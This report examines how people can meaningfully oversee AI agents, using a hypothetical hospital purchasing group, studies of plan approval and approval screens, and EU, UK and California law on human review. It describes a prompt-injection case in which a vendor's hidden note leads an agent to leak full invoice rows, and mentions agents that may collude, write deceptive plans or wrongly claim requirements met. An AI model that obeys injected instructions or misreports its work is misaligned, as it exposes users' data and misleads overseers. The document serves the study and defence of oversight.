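None of these tests randomly assigned real work to human review with or without a filter. A Swedish trial called MASAI did something close to this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

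The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial met its target, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

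Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If workload means the number of readings, this implies that about one examination in nine went to two readers.

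This is the strongest evidence that a risk score can redirect experts' attention without making their work less accurate. But the software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from sending examinations to different numbers of readers. A radiologist also still read every mammogram, whereas the hospital group's filter would leave 320 plans a day unread.

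Breast cancer screening offers some evidence on that more drastic step. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI and radiologists assessed the same examinations. AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.93 to 1.04). The purchasing filter would be harder to keep accurate, because new agents, products and suppliers can change what a harmful plan looks like from one month to the next, so the group would have to keep testing it.

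The Swedish researchers could estimate how many cancers each method missed only because they followed the women for two years. The hospital group needs a similar way to trace mistakes to the plans that caused them. It could print the plan's number on every delivery. A ward that opens a box of latex gloves could then report which plan they came from and whether the filter sent that plan to a buyer.

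## Making a plan something a person can judge

When the filter sends the glove order to a buyer, she may still approve it if her screen shows only a lower price and the word "equivalent". Her chance of noticing the latex depends on how much of the agent's work she has to approve at once, and on what she can see of it. (All figures about the hospital group are again illustrative.)

### Steps, plans and standing rules

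The group could ask her to approve each step as it comes up, the whole plan, or a standing rule that covers many future plans. A single step takes little time to read, but she may not be able to judge it without knowing the rest of the plan. Cancelling an order for gloves, for example, is dangerous unless another delivery is on its way. With the whole plan, she can see how the steps fit together, but she has to approve it before anyone knows exactly how the agent will carry it out. A standing rule needs the most thought, because nobody will read most of the plans it covers.

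Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more often. That may well be right, since a plan is easier to judge than a shell command.

But the same gap could appear even if users read plans no more closely than single steps, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, whether he sees them one at a time or in a plan, and rejects a plan if he objects to any step in it. He would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real plans vary in length and objections are not independent, so this is probably not the whole explanation, but the two rates alone can't rule it out.

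Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a command, because the agent has not started work and the user can ask for a different approach in a sentence. Refusing a command may leave a task half finished. People may also ask for plans mostly when a task is difficult and the agent is more likely to misunderstand it. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with paid testers, putting the dangerous command in a plan for half of them and in a permission prompt for the rest.

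### What belongs in a standing rule

In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with no effective limit. Otherwise, about half did. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

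These users weren't necessarily careless. A developer who has approved the same test script fifty times learns nothing from the fifty-first prompt. A rule allowing that script would spare him one kind of interruption, but he is tempted to allow all of Python because that would spare him dozens, even though the broader rule would also allow a Python program that deletes his files.

The hospital group could write a much narrower rule for printer paper:

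> Agents may reorder item P-20 (A4 paper) from the current supplier, at up to $30 a box, with no more than 50 boxes in an order and 200 in a month. The rule ends on 31 March, or earlier if the supplier changes the product. The office-supplies buyer is responsible for the rule.

The item number keeps an agent from treating photo paper as the approved paper. The monthly total stops it from splitting one large order into ten small ones, and the end date makes someone review the rule after prices or agents have changed. The limits also cap what could be wasted under this rule at 200 × $30, or $6,000, a month, and the group could probably return much of the paper.

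A price limit is less useful for gloves, because even a cheap box of latex gloves could cause a severe allergic reaction. A rule for gloves should list the products each ward accepts, and a committee may be better able to write it than a buyer.

If 100 of the day's 400 plans were routine reorders, reading them carefully would take 1,200 minutes, more than the 960 minutes the group budgets each day for careful reviews. Writing a rule for the reorders might take an hour or two. The buyers should still include these orders in their random checks, since a mistake in a rule affects every order placed under it.

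### What happened when people edited the plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it helps to let people change a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The study recruited 248 people online and gave each of them six everyday tasks, with an AI assistant that wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair contained flaws. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were correct.

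The researchers split the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan before it ran, one could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither.

Editing improved one of the flawed plans. The currency task required two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept the original plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

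On average, though, editing made the plans slightly worse. On the researchers' scale from 1 to 5, the original plans averaged 3.8. Plans that people could edit averaged 3.6 or 3.7, depending on whether those people also supervised the actions. The original plan for setting alarms had the highest score, 5, but the average fell to 4.3 among people who could edit it but not supervise the actions. The assistant then set the alarms correctly 75% of the time, compared with 95% when people had no part in the task.

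Some of this decline may be due to the software's unusual format, since a plan lost marks if it combined two actions in one step. The researchers also excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which probably made editing look a little better than it was.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. A judgement counted as right if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. About 50% of judgements were right in all four conditions, so editing did not help people decide which plans to trust. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 50%, and many participants came close to that. In the groups that could not edit, 81% to 97% trusted each of the correct plans, and only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the flawed ones. One person who could edit the plans reported mostly leaving them alone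 because "they looked fine".

The assistant in the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but the ones they still make may be no easier to notice. The flawed plans were clearly organised and covered most of what each task required, and a better model's flawed plans would probably look at least as convincing. Editing a plan lets a buyer use what she already knows, such as which ward refuses latex, but it helps her little if she has no idea that anything is wrong.

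### Between the approved plan and the action

Even a plan with the top rating can lead to the wrong action. In the same experiment, the assistant had such a plan in 717 cases and still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce an action the software could run.

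For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time without human involvement and 23% of the time when people could check each action but not edit the plan. By checking actions, some people therefore caught errors that no review of the plan could have caught, although most still missed them. He et al. conclude that involving people helped more consistently while the assistant was acting than while it was planning.

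An agent may also have to make decisions that nobody anticipated when approving its plan. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, an assumption that affects the price. A plan to "look up the ticket prices" would have included neither the estimate nor the assumption about where the family lived.

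Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research by Dhanorkar that Mitchell and colleagues cite. But the action that runs may not be the one the user approved, according to research on coding agents that Hossain and colleagues cite.

A person therefore needs a chance to step in after approving the plan, and has to see the evidence before an order goes out to have any control over it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from an American research institute, argues that users must have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small divergences become serious failures. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives four requirements for oversight while an agent is running: a limit on what the agent may do on its own authority, a checkpoint whose timing reflects the risk, an independent basis for the reviewer's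 judgement, and a way to stop the action.

The hospital group could apply this without asking the buyer to approve every step. When she approves a plan, the purchasing system would store the item number, quantity, price, supplier and destination. Just before the order goes out, the system would check it against those details and send it if they match. If the supplier has run out and the agent has substituted another glove, the order would go back to the buyer with the change marked. Three participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study similarly asked for a clearer display of what had changed since the previous plan.

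### Choosing between competing plans

Someone who sees only one plan may not realise that there was a better one. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed the *open agency model*, in which AI systems draft several plans, other AI systems criticise them, and people choose. His article *Role Architectures* applies this to language models, dividing a large task into proposing, evaluating, selecting, carrying out and updating plans. AI systems help people evaluate and understand the options before they choose. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in stages, so that people can revise it as results come in.

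Drexler wants to use highly capable AI for important work without relying on a single system with goals of its own. He argues that this can work even with systems that usually do what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, as long as no single proposal, criticism or action can do much damage. Dividing the work among more roles adds little expense, because one model can often fill several of them with different instructions, and additional checks use computer time instead of salaries.

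The buyer might see three plans for the gloves. The first switches every ward to the cheaper supplier, the second keeps the current supplier in return for a discount, and the third switches every ward except the allergy ward. The third plan gives her a reason to ask why that ward might need different gloves, even before she reads the criticisms.

Some people using agents seem to want alternatives. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' agent interrupted people to ask for approval, four of the 12 wanted to propose something else rather than only accept or reject its suggestion.

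In an online discussion of Drexler's proposal, one reader objected that choosing between finished plans gives the AI system very little information about what people want. A choice among N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits. Even if evaluators could read four billion proposals and pick the best, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, while a single proposal for an advanced task would contain thousands of bytes. The reader suggested having people compare proposals two at a time and give feedback after each comparison. By the same formula, choosing among three glove plans conveys about 1.6 bits. A comment such as "the allergy ward needs latex-free gloves" would improve the next set of plans more, so the group should let buyers write one.

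Another reader doubted that dividing the work would make it safer. Well-behaved parts can still behave badly together, much as a company of decent people can do harm, and someone has to understand the whole as well as the parts. The parts might also collude. A single agent could also have a budget and a deadline and write down its plans, so these are not advantages of dividing the work. A written plan may be deceptive, and this reader wanted researchers to examine what happens inside the model while it writes one.

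For a purchasing office, the larger danger is that the same model drafts and criticises the plan, and misreads the specification both times. The critic, like the filter, should therefore have facts that the first agent did not use. The buyer's final choice helps only if the buyer understands how the plans differ.

Comparing plans also takes time. If reading three plans and their criticisms takes 30 minutes, the buyers' 960 minutes of daily review time cover 32 comparisons instead of 80 ordinary reviews. A comparison may be worthwhile for a year's supply of gloves, but hardly for a routine reorder. *Role Architectures* is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment on whether people choose better by comparing plans this way.

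### Showing what an action would lead to

For a plan that needs only one review, the group can still improve the screen. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to connect the file with the earlier copying step and with the original instruction to send only totals.

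Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that makes this connection for the user. It follows four principles:

- quote the user's original instruction word for word
- show the exact action that will run, taken from a record of the agent's activity and not from the agent's description, and check again if it changes
- state in one place what the action and the earlier steps would do together
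- link each claim to its evidence, and show where evidence is missing.

In the invoice example, the screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the user has to compare the action with the instruction and decide.

The researchers tested the Consent Ledger and three other screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

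| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the full log, but arranged them around the consequence. After adjusting for differences in the tasks, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either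 screen.

People also approved slightly fewer safe requests with the fuller screens, so they may have become more cautious. But they became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, with sensitivity rising from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.8 with the Consent Ledger. Professional buyers who see a harmful plan only occasionally might benefit less than the volunteers, who saw one in half of their requests.

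The Consent Ledger takes about twice as long to read as a plain prompt, which matters when there are more requests than anyone can read. Suppose reviewers have just enough time to see every request as a plain prompt, and would stop 45% of the unsafe ones. With the Consent Ledger they could review only about half of the requests. They would stop 76% of the unsafe ones in that half, or about 37% of the total if the other half ran unread. The better screen would therefore let more harm through, unless a filter chose the half to review. If the filter put at least 60% of the unsafe requests in that half, the Consent Ledger would do better than the plain prompt. (These figures treat the median times as averages.)

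### An approval screen for the glove order

Suppose an agent combines the allergy ward's request for gloves with requests from other wards in the morning, then proposes a single order from a cheaper supplier in the afternoon. The table compares the screen the buyer sees now with one based on the four principles.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Not shown | "Latex-free gloves only" (allergy ward, 3 February) |
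| Action | Switch examination gloves to a cheaper equivalent | Cancel order 2071 for 400 boxes of nitrile gloves. Order 400 boxes of item G-118 from a new supplier for $2,960 |
| Effect | Saves $640 | Item G-118 contains latex. The allergy ward would receive 60 of the 400 boxes, and its nitrile gloves would not arrive |
| Evidence | None | Links to the supplier's specification, the delivery list and the step at 9:14 that combined the requests |
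| Missing information | Not shown | No record of how many nitrile gloves the allergy ward has in stock |

The buyer no longer has to suspect a problem before she can find it. She can also reject the 60 boxes for the allergy ward and approve the other 340, if the screen lets her. The new version still leaves the decision to her, because she may know something that isn't in the records, for example that the allergy ward moved last week and a different ward now uses its old delivery address.

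Like the filter, the screen should take its facts from the catalogue and the purchasing records, not from the agent. If the catalogue does not list the material, the screen should show "material not recorded", because leaving the line out would make the order look safer than it is.

Once the purchasing system can check "contains latex" against "latex-free only", it can also block the order without human review. Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocked actions in this way. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two agents, it reduced the number that led to a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed only four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. They suggest leaving the clear cases to software and sending people the cases it can't settle. The buyer would then mostly see glove orders where the material isn't listed or the ward's instruction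 is ambiguous.

This depends on good records. When the researchers removed part of the activity log, the software detected 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. With the log incomplete, blocking every uncertain case also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. A hospital group with an incomplete product catalogue would have the same problem, and might gain more from filling in the missing entries than from redesigning its approval screen.

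### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. After watching people struggle with long lists of the agent's steps, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with this screen and half with the ordinary one. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

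People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But the total number of correct judgements was only slightly higher, at 37 out of 48 compared with 35. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new screen and 3.6 with the ordinary one. With the new screen, people who caught an error were less confident, averaging 4.2, than those who missed one.

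With only 12 people, all of these differences are uncertain. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it. Still, an organisation that measured only speed and confidence would probably have adopted the new screen and believed its reviewers had become more accurate.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed it as met. The Consent Ledger is meant to avoid this by using a separate record of what the agent did. Volunteers who used it judged their own accuracy better than those who used any other screen, so a more informative screen need not produce false confidence.

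Showing the assumptions seems more promising than showing ticks. In an earlier test with 12 people, the same team compared three ways to summarise an agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain part of the gap. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For the glove order, the useful assumption would be "all wards can use the same glove". The buyer can disagree with that at a glance, but would struggle to find it in a list of the agent's steps.

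### Reasons, second readers, rotation and AI critiques

Requiring a buyer to give her reasons before she can approve a plan is meant to make her think about it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing such *cognitive forcing functions*, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in a 2021 experiment that these can reduce over-reliance on AI. But people can easily give a reason without checking anything. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgement, one who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

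A specific question would be harder to answer without reading the plan. The purchasing system could prompt the buyer to enter what the gloves are made of and which document lists the material. This prompt should come before the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If the question adds a minute to each review, the buyers can read about 74 plans a day instead of 80. The group could limit it to purchases where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

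Adding a second reader takes far more of the buyers' time. With the filter described earlier, the buyers read 64 escalated plans a day, including 7 harmful ones, and stop 4.9 of them. If two buyers read each plan, the group has time for only 32. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would stop 91% of the harmful plans they read. They would stop more than 4.9 only if the filter put at least 5.4 of the 7 harmful plans among those 32. Few filters are that accurate, so the group should save second readings for a handful of purchases. The second reader should not see the first one's decision. A nurse from the ward would often be a better second reader than another buyer because she would look for different problems.

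Rotation costs less, but there is less evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills. The paper bases these proposals on research into automation and does not test them. The hospital group could easily try a version, since its buyers already spend part of each day on calls to suppliers and other purchasing work. They could review in blocks of about an hour with that work in between, instead of for several hours at a stretch. Each buyer could also place some orders by hand to maintain the knowledge she needs to judge an agent's orders. The group could use its seeded test plans to compare detection rates at the start and end of a block.

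An AI-written critique could point the buyer straight to the latex. It could also reassure her when it finds nothing. Suppose she stops 70% of harmful plans without help. A critic identifies the defect in 60% of them, and she then stops 95% of those. In the other 40% the critique reports no problem, and she reads less carefully. Her overall detection rate is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × r

where r is the share she still stops when the critique has missed the defect. If r is 0.5, she stops 77% of harmful plans and the critic has helped. If r falls to 0.25, she stops 67%, which is worse than having no critic. The two come out equal when r is about 0.33.

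Hossain and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own screen, since a confident but mistaken summary could cause the over-reliance it is meant to prevent. They call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong or incomplete summaries. The hospital group could run a small version by attaching critiques to its seeded test plans, including some critiques that miss the defect. To make reassurance less likely, it could have the critic list what it checked and what it could not check, and show the buyer the critique only after she has recorded her first decision.

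## What the law asks of the person who signs

The main laws on automated decisions would not stop the hospital group from letting its agents order gloves without human approval. Those laws protect people from certain decisions about them, such as being refused a loan or a job, and a glove order is not a decision about a person. If the gloves injured a patient, she could still sue the group for negligence, whether or not a buyer had signed the order.

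The group's legal position changes if the agents also screen applicants for ward jobs. Suppose each plan proposes to interview or reject one applicant, and a recruiter approves or refuses it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California all regulate such decisions, and what the recruiter does before she signs matters in all three.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. Purchasing is not on the Act's list, so these duties probably would not apply to the glove agents, but they would apply to the screening agents.

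The recruiter's signature doesn't change the system's high-risk classification. The legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A system that only does a narrow preparatory task can fall outside the category, but not if it profiles people, as a system that ranks job applicants does.

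Article 14 of the Act deals with the design of the system. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
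- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

This law is one of the few that mention automation bias by name, but it requires only that the overseer can stay aware of it. That may offer limited protection, since participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most hidden defects despite a warning.

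The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a station camera to a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks are useful because a second checker who sees the first one's answer is likely to repeat it. However, if the two-person check would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match could do some of its worst damage.

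Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital group would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the group had reason to think the system presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend the system's use and inform the provider and the authorities.

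Neither article specifies how many cases one person may handle or how long she should have for each. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A provider could still limit caseload, because deployers must follow its instructions for use. If those instructions required 12 minutes of review for each application, the group would have to comply. But a company that sells screening software by promising to save time has little reason to write such an instruction.

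None of these duties applies to the group yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital group that installs screening software in 2027 might therefore use it for years without owing its applicants any of these duties.

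Official guidance on what counts as adequate oversight is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus lists Articles 14 and 26 among the subjects for further guidelines, which are still to come. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. A draft European standard also covers human oversight. Its comment period ends on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

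Even with a finished standard, somebody would have to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and expects compliance tests to be complex. From December 2027, a separate duty will require some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their human oversight. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. This may be an opportunity to add one line to the template for the number of cases per reviewer and the minutes each case needs.

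### When a signature does not count as human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

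Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation cannot escape it just by having an employee sign every decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement cannot be fabricated, and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Staff at the UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

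The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that employees in Kraków had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic.

Later that year the EU's highest court went further, in a case where nobody had been accused of rubber-stamping. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, concerned a German woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

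The Court had to decide whether the score itself was a "decision" under Article 22, which applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the term can include a "measure", so the Court read it broadly enough to cover a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for its effect, the German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already the automated decision.

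The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not have the details. The applicant would lose a right the GDPR was meant to give her. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

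The judgment focuses on how much the machine's output influences a decision, rather than on who signs it. A bank employee can have full authority to approve a loan, but the credit score may have effectively decided the outcome before she sees the application. The Court did not measure how much the banks relied on the score and instead accepted the German court's description of how lenders used it, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A recruiter's approval rate would not show how much she relies on the agent, but her results on test plans with planted errors would be useful evidence.

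Spatola cites the researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the legal distinction between automated and human decisions too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. SCHUFA softens this distinction but does not remove it. A recruiter who gives a score some weight, but not decisive weight, remains outside Article 22 even if the score badly distorts her judgment.

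### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though a minister can make regulations about it.

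Whether the reviewer meets the legal standard also matters less in the UK, because organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they inform the person affected, let her respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using the technology must comply from January 2027. The rules cover larger for-profit businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must "know how to interpret and use" the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

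This is the most concrete of the four definitions, but it is weak where SCHUFA is strongest, on human decisions that rely heavily on a score. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that part before adopting the rules. If a Californian recruiter analyses each application and then follows the score every time, the system appears to fall outside the rules. In the EU, the same habit might mean that the score counts as the decision.

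| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time or number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can override the output and stop the system | Necessary competence and training | Understands the system's limits and interprets its output | Not mentioned, though "necessary support" might include time |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | Considers all the relevant data | Not mentioned |
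| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the extent of profiling matters | Not mentioned |
| California rules | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Not mentioned |

The other three columns matter only if the condition in the last one is met. If an employer doubles the number of applications overnight, the recruiter keeps her authority, her training and her access to the files, but she has less time for each application. Spatola argues that governments should evaluate whether a task allows realistic scrutiny under time pressure, and test whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. None of the four rules expressly requires either.

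### Who answers for a bad approval

All these laws place their duties on organisations. If the hospital group breached Article 26, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The recruiter would not pay the fine, but she could lose her job, and her name would be the one on the record.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The Straits Times quotes Elish as writing that the human in a complex automated system may become, by accident or by design, the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

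One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. They made a serious mistake, but the panel didn't show them whether the valve was actually closed. Elish argues that blame in such accidents tends to fall on the people nearest to the controls rather than on those who designed the system around them. The buyer who approved latex gloves from a screen showing only a price and the word "equivalent" would be in much the same position.

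Requiring a named signer guards against the opposite danger, that nobody is held responsible. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, but those customers could not explain the score. With AI agents, the hospital group could blame the software company, which could blame the maker of the underlying model, which could blame the group's instructions. A name on the approval gives an injured person someone to approach first, and gives the signer a reason to check the plan. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times. A senior engineer at least has the knowledge and standing to refuse.

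Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. A named signer is valuable if she controls what she signs for, but a recruiter's manager controls how many applications the recruiter receives. Britain's rules for senior bank managers follow this logic. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The hospital group could likewise record who set the number of plans per reviewer, as well as who approved each plan. If a harmful plan then passed a three-minute review, the inquiry would start with the person who set the reviewer's workload.

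### A recruiter with three minutes

Suppose a recruiter receives 100 screening plans a day and has five hours to review them, or 3 minutes each, when a careful review takes 12 minutes. She has ten years' experience, can refuse any plan, and can see every application on her screen.

The reviewer meets the requirements for authority and competence everywhere, but has difficulty with the one for information. The 2018 guidelines expect her to consider all the relevant data, and she has only a quarter of the time she needs to read a full application, the references and the agent's reasons. In California, glancing at the score would not count as analysing it with other relevant information. Her lack of time can therefore matter legally, though only indirectly, because it limits what she can read.

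The AI Act can be read in two ways here. The group could argue that it had appointed a qualified person with the power to override the system, and that staffing was its own decision. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, and that "necessary support" includes enough hours.

Under the GDPR, the group would also have to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A logged click is very weak evidence of compliance. Results from tests seeded with errors would be stronger evidence, though no rule sets a sufficient detection rate.

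| Question | State of the law |
|---|---|
| Can a token signature make a decision human? | Largely settled in the EU: it cannot |
| Can a score itself be the decision? | Settled for credit scores on which lenders draw strongly. The EU's highest court did not decide the case of a recommendation that an organisation produces for its own staff |
| Does human sign-off take a system out of the high-risk category? | The Commission's draft guidelines answer no, but they are not binding |
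| Does the AI Act require enough time for each case? | Untested, and the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| How much involvement is "meaningful" in the UK? | The Act sets no minimum |
| What must a reviewer do in California? | Clear on paper, but businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply |

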